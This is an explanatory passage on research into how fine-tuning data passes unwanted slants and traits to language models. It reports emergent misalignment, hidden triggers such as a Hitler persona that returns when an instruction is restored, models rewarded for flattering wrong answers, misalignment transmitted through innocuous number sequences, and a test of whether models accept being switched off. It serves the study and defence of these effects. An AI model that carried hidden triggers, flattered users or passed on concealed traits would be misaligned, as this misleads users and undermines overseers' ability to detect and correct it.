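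This is encouraging for evaluative framing, because it suggests that a developer can keep a text and change what the model infers from it. But the remedy was incomplete in GPT-4.1. When Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside a request about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. In GPT-4o, the rate for the educational version was only 0.3%.

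*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea to any trait that a developer can describe. Before each training example, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removes these instructions before the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

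Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. In the invented figures for the tariff article, raising the probability of "wretched" from 0.001 to 0.2 lowered the loss by 5.3. Suppose the article follows the instruction "You are a columnist who hates the new water tariff", which raises the model's initial probability of "wretched" to 0.1. Training it up to 0.2 then lowers the loss by only 0.7, while learning the price lowers the loss by as much as before.

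Two findings support this explanation. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks and from unpopular aesthetic tastes. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a very similar one that left out the error did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model invented associations, such as that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and found that an instruction relying on such an association worked only after the model had learned it. Wichers and co-workers, who developed the method independently, report in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that instructions which draw out the unwanted behaviour more strongly also suppress it better after training.

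One drawback of the method is that, in GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals. The method also needs a model that follows instructions, so it has little effect on base models. This limits its use because much evaluative text enters during pretraining.

Inoculation can also leave unintended triggers. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when the instruction was removed, but did so nearly every time when it was restored. They also identified as Hitler at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction,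 "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict.

Some conditional behaviour may be acceptable for evaluative framing. For example, a model should be able to write a hostile column about a tariff when a user asks for one. It would be worse if the instruction "Don't be hostile about the tariff" made the model hostile.

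Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the problem with a small set of clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples, which made up 5% of the data, until they filled a quarter of the training run. They gave the clean examples varied instructions that did not request the unwanted trait, and put the inoculation prompt only on the rest of the data. Across six pairs of traits, the models then showed the unwanted trait less often when not asked for it, and kept more of the wanted one than with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples but inoculating all of them gave a smaller improvement, so the varied instructions also helped.

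Treating tainted examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted trait, but inoculating clean examples did little harm. A developer sorting the tariff articles should therefore put any doubtful ones in the slanted set.

### Labelling each slant

While an inoculation prompt requests one unwanted trait, *evaluation-conditioned training* labels every example with the standard it meets, and the model is then prompted for a better standard when in use. In August 2026, Harris, Corra and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026), using political writing from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In the main condition, each answer's label gave its editorial position. A control used the same labels in random order. The test used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and a judge model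 assessed whether the trained model handled paired requests from opposite sides equally well.

| Training | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the benefit came from accurate information about the slant rather than from the extra words in the prompt. But fine-tuning on unlabelled answers had lowered the model's even-handedness by 32 points, and correct labels recovered only 15 of them. A developer who didn't need the slanted data would have done better to leave it out. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

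The second experiment rewarded flattery. Qwen2.5-7B checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a mistake earned more than correcting it whenever s was above 1. The label described how suggestible the evaluator was, and in the test it described one who was not suggestible at all. The model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time after training without labels, 47.6% with shuffled labels and 21.6% with correct ones. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to use the label and three remained as flattering as before.

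Labels are attractive for news because they preserve the slanted text and its facts, but someone has to determine each article's slant. Neither experiment asked the model for a moral verdict. A natural next test would be to label the tariff articles "written by an opponent" or "written by a supporter", then ask the model for an impartial reporter's view.

### Persona vectors and removable weights

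A developer can alter the model's internal activity while it learns instead of changing the text, for example with Anthropic's persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the model's average activity for responses that show a trait and its average for responses that do not. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz's framing direction is also a difference between averages, but it compares different groups. A developer can monitor how far a model moves along the persona vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model answers.

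A developer can also use the vector to keep the model from learning a trait, by adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies contempt for the tariff, the weights need to change less to predict contemptuous articles. Inoculation prompting follows the same logic but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others in nine experiments, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait. In their own method, they train a small removable set of weights, called an adapter, to show the unwanted trait. They then freeze the adapter, attach it while the model learns the task, and discard it afterwards. On average, adapters gave the best combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the margins of error were too wide to show how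 much better they were. The simplest version of the adapter method suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than persona vectors or inoculation prompts did.

The comparison was clearer for three traits that instructions could not elicit: a cipher the model had not learned, hate speech it refused to write, and flattery in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompts were among the worst methods for these traits, while adapters did well on all three and persona vectors on two. Simple adapters also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompts. Adapters and persona vectors may therefore suit base models better, although nobody has tried them on evaluative framing in pretraining.

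Riché and colleagues also tested a penalty for changing the model's predictions on neutral text. It performed worst overall, even when they chose the best of three strengths for each experiment. The penalty discourages every kind of spread, including the kind a developer wants.

Persona vectors and adapters both require access to the model's internals, and someone has to name the unwanted trait in advance. For example, a developer who trains a model on answers about country music may never think to suppress a view on immigration.

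### Finding a slant nobody named

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried to remove this last requirement in May 2026 with a method called GRASP. It begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run. At each part of the model that training changed, the researchers calculate the single strongest pattern in the change, a pair of directions u and v that describes what the model reacts to and how it responds. They then discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the start. In the second run, they subtract the part of each update that follows this pattern:

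g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ,

where g is the update that a batch of examples calls for and ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern it contains. Whatever the model already knew along that direction stays in place. The second run only stops it from relying on that direction more than before.

The central assumption is that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. For this to hold, the slant must push the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task itself is varied and pushes them in many directions. The slant must also surprise the pretrained model much more than the task does. Under these conditions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the pattern they find and the true slant is at least

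1 − 2T / (S√r),

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here S is the average strength of the slant's push on the weights, T is the strength of the task's average push, r is the number of directions over which the task spreads, and a match of 1 is perfect.

If the slant is ten times as strong as the task and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. If the task is instead ten times as strong as the slant, the formula gives a minimum of −3, which is uninformative because a match is never below 0. The strongest pattern might then be the task itself, and subtracting it would remove what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it.

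A hundred articles in the voice of one angry columnist might meet the assumption. Ordinary news coverage probably would not, because a pretrained model already predicts complaints about higher charges, and different reporters complain in different ways. The method therefore suits a small curated dataset better than the mixture of voices in pretraining.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested it on three datasets, which they chose because the assumptions plausibly held. On insecure code, it reduced coherent misaligned answers from 4.0% to zero and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. On bad medical advice, it reduced them from 2.7% to 0.5%. The third test is closer to evaluative framing because it used financial discussions that people wrote on Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then measured how often the model's answers on subjects such as healthcare and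 gun control leaned right.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Right-leaning answers | Quality of financial advice (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning with GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 |

GRASP removed a little over half of the political drift, and the model trained with it gave better financial advice than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But both fine-tuned models gave worse advice than the original, so no developer would have wanted either. This result shows that GRASP can reduce drift caused by human writing, but not that it can do so while a model learns something useful.

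### Checks before and after training

None of these remedies is complete, so developers also need to test for remaining carry-over. The few-shot preview by Graham and colleagues, which puts training examples in the prompt before any fine-tuning, largely failed to predict the effect of right-leaning economics on other subjects. Graham and colleagues also tried it on two datasets from other researchers. On one, which trained a model to claim consciousness, the preview gave an average score of 27.4%, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%, while telling the model to adopt the persona gave 82.3%. On the other, which contained insecure code, the preview showed no broad misalignment. Graham and colleagues count this as the correct result, since a prompt cannot override safety training as fine-tuning can, but a developer who relied on the preview would have had no warning of the misalignment that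 fine-tuning could cause.

Asking questions on unrelated subjects can reveal carry-over that the preview misses, but only on subjects the testers thought to include. The experiments on conditional misalignment suggest asking each question twice, once plainly and once in a format that resembles the training text.

Researchers also need to know how large a change could be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes a test of dispositions such as whether a model accepts being switched off. The test uses 35 harmful requests and 30 questions for each of two dispositions, with each question asked in six wordings. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model and, as expected, found no difference. He then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, and the test reliably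 detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the model's own answers, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge does.

The harmful advice changed only some dispositions, which a single overall score would not have shown. Reasoning hid the change even more. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its behaviour after training on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from its behaviour after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, its answers and the readings of its internal activity both grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. In Apsel and Jones's word tests, reasoning greatly reduced some models' stereotype scores, but Kaplan's result raises the possibility that the associations were still there and would reappear whenever an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

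The test would need changes to measure carry-over, because Kaplan requires every question to have an aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute, and the question of whether a water tariff is fair has no such answer. A developer could instead record how often a model calls the tariff fair before and after training, and use the same comparison of a model with itself to find the margin of error.

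### Preferences that pass through numbers

Every method that edits wording relies on the unwanted influence being visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that it is not always visible. They told one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

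Misalignment passed between models in the same way. The researchers had a teacher model trained on insecure code generate numbers, then removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The student model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. Putting the owl-loving teacher's numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not change its preferences, so a few-shot test before training would not have revealed the effect.

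Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer of this kind is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a squared-error loss. Suppose a small amount of training moves the teacher's weights by Δ. Its outputs on any input then change by about JΔ, where J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that imitates those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

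Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher even when the imitated outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, so using a student with a different starting point seemed an easy precaution. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer also occurs, though more weakly, between small models that differ in starting weights, training data, size or design. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference for the target animal than any comparison student had, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point, although the largest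 increase was 61 points.

In the Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. New sequences drawn at random using the teacher's number frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect. Statistical analysis could find this pattern, but people reading the numbers would not connect it with elephants.

Tang and colleagues also found that how a teacher model's training text is written affects what the teacher passes on. They used synthetic documents to train teachers to prefer bears, then trained students on the teachers' next-token probabilities. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the beginning substantially reduced transfer, though the teacher's preference stayed about as strong. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened transfer. A teacher's stated preference is therefore not a reliable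 guide to what its students will learn.

This matters for neutral rewriting because, in practice, a language model would do the rewriting. If that model had learned to judge the tariff negatively, its neutral articles might pass that judgement on. A developer can reduce the risk by using a rewriter from a different model family and by checking how the rewriter judges the tariff before using it. Human-written text should not carry this kind of signal, since no teacher model produced it.

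### What removing evaluation could cost

Developers might not want to remove all evaluative wording from training text, even if they could. Models learn from this wording what people find cruel or unfair, and a reporter's disapproval is sometimes evidence of harm.

Minder and colleagues found benefits from moral reflections, and Tice and colleagues found benefits from favourable documents about AI. In both cases the text contained reasons or examples of good conduct, so these results support keeping moral argument more than keeping emotional or evaluative adjectives.

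Gilligan-Lee and colleagues similarly argue for removing a misleading link between a task and some other factor while leaving the model's knowledge of that factor intact, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. In the medical experiment, they compared GRASP with deleting the suspect direction from the model's activity whenever it answered. Both nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but deletion also made the model refuse 65 of 800 general questions, compared with 10 under GRASP, and halved its score on the medical task it had learned. A model that can no longer represent disapproval might have similar trouble with questions that depend on it, though the experiment did not involve moral knowledge.

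Removing evaluative wording from training text could weaken a model's understanding of moral questions, but no study has tested this by comparing a model trained on ordinary text with one trained on the same text without that wording. The size of the loss is therefore a guess, and it probably depends on how much is removed. Neutralising a hundred articles about a water tariff would have almost no effect on a pretrained model, which has already been trained on millions of other complaints. The loss could be large if the whole pretraining corpus were neutralised.

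Attributing a judgement to the people who made it might preserve most of the knowledge with less of the slant. "The council's wretched tariff" could become "a tariff that many residents called wretched, mainly because large families pay more". This keeps the residents' disapproval and their reason for it, without presenting the disapproval as the writer's own. The new wording is accurate only if residents did say so. It also still places "wretched" close to "tariff", so some carry-over could remain if models learn associations between neighbouring words as well as the meaning of the sentence.
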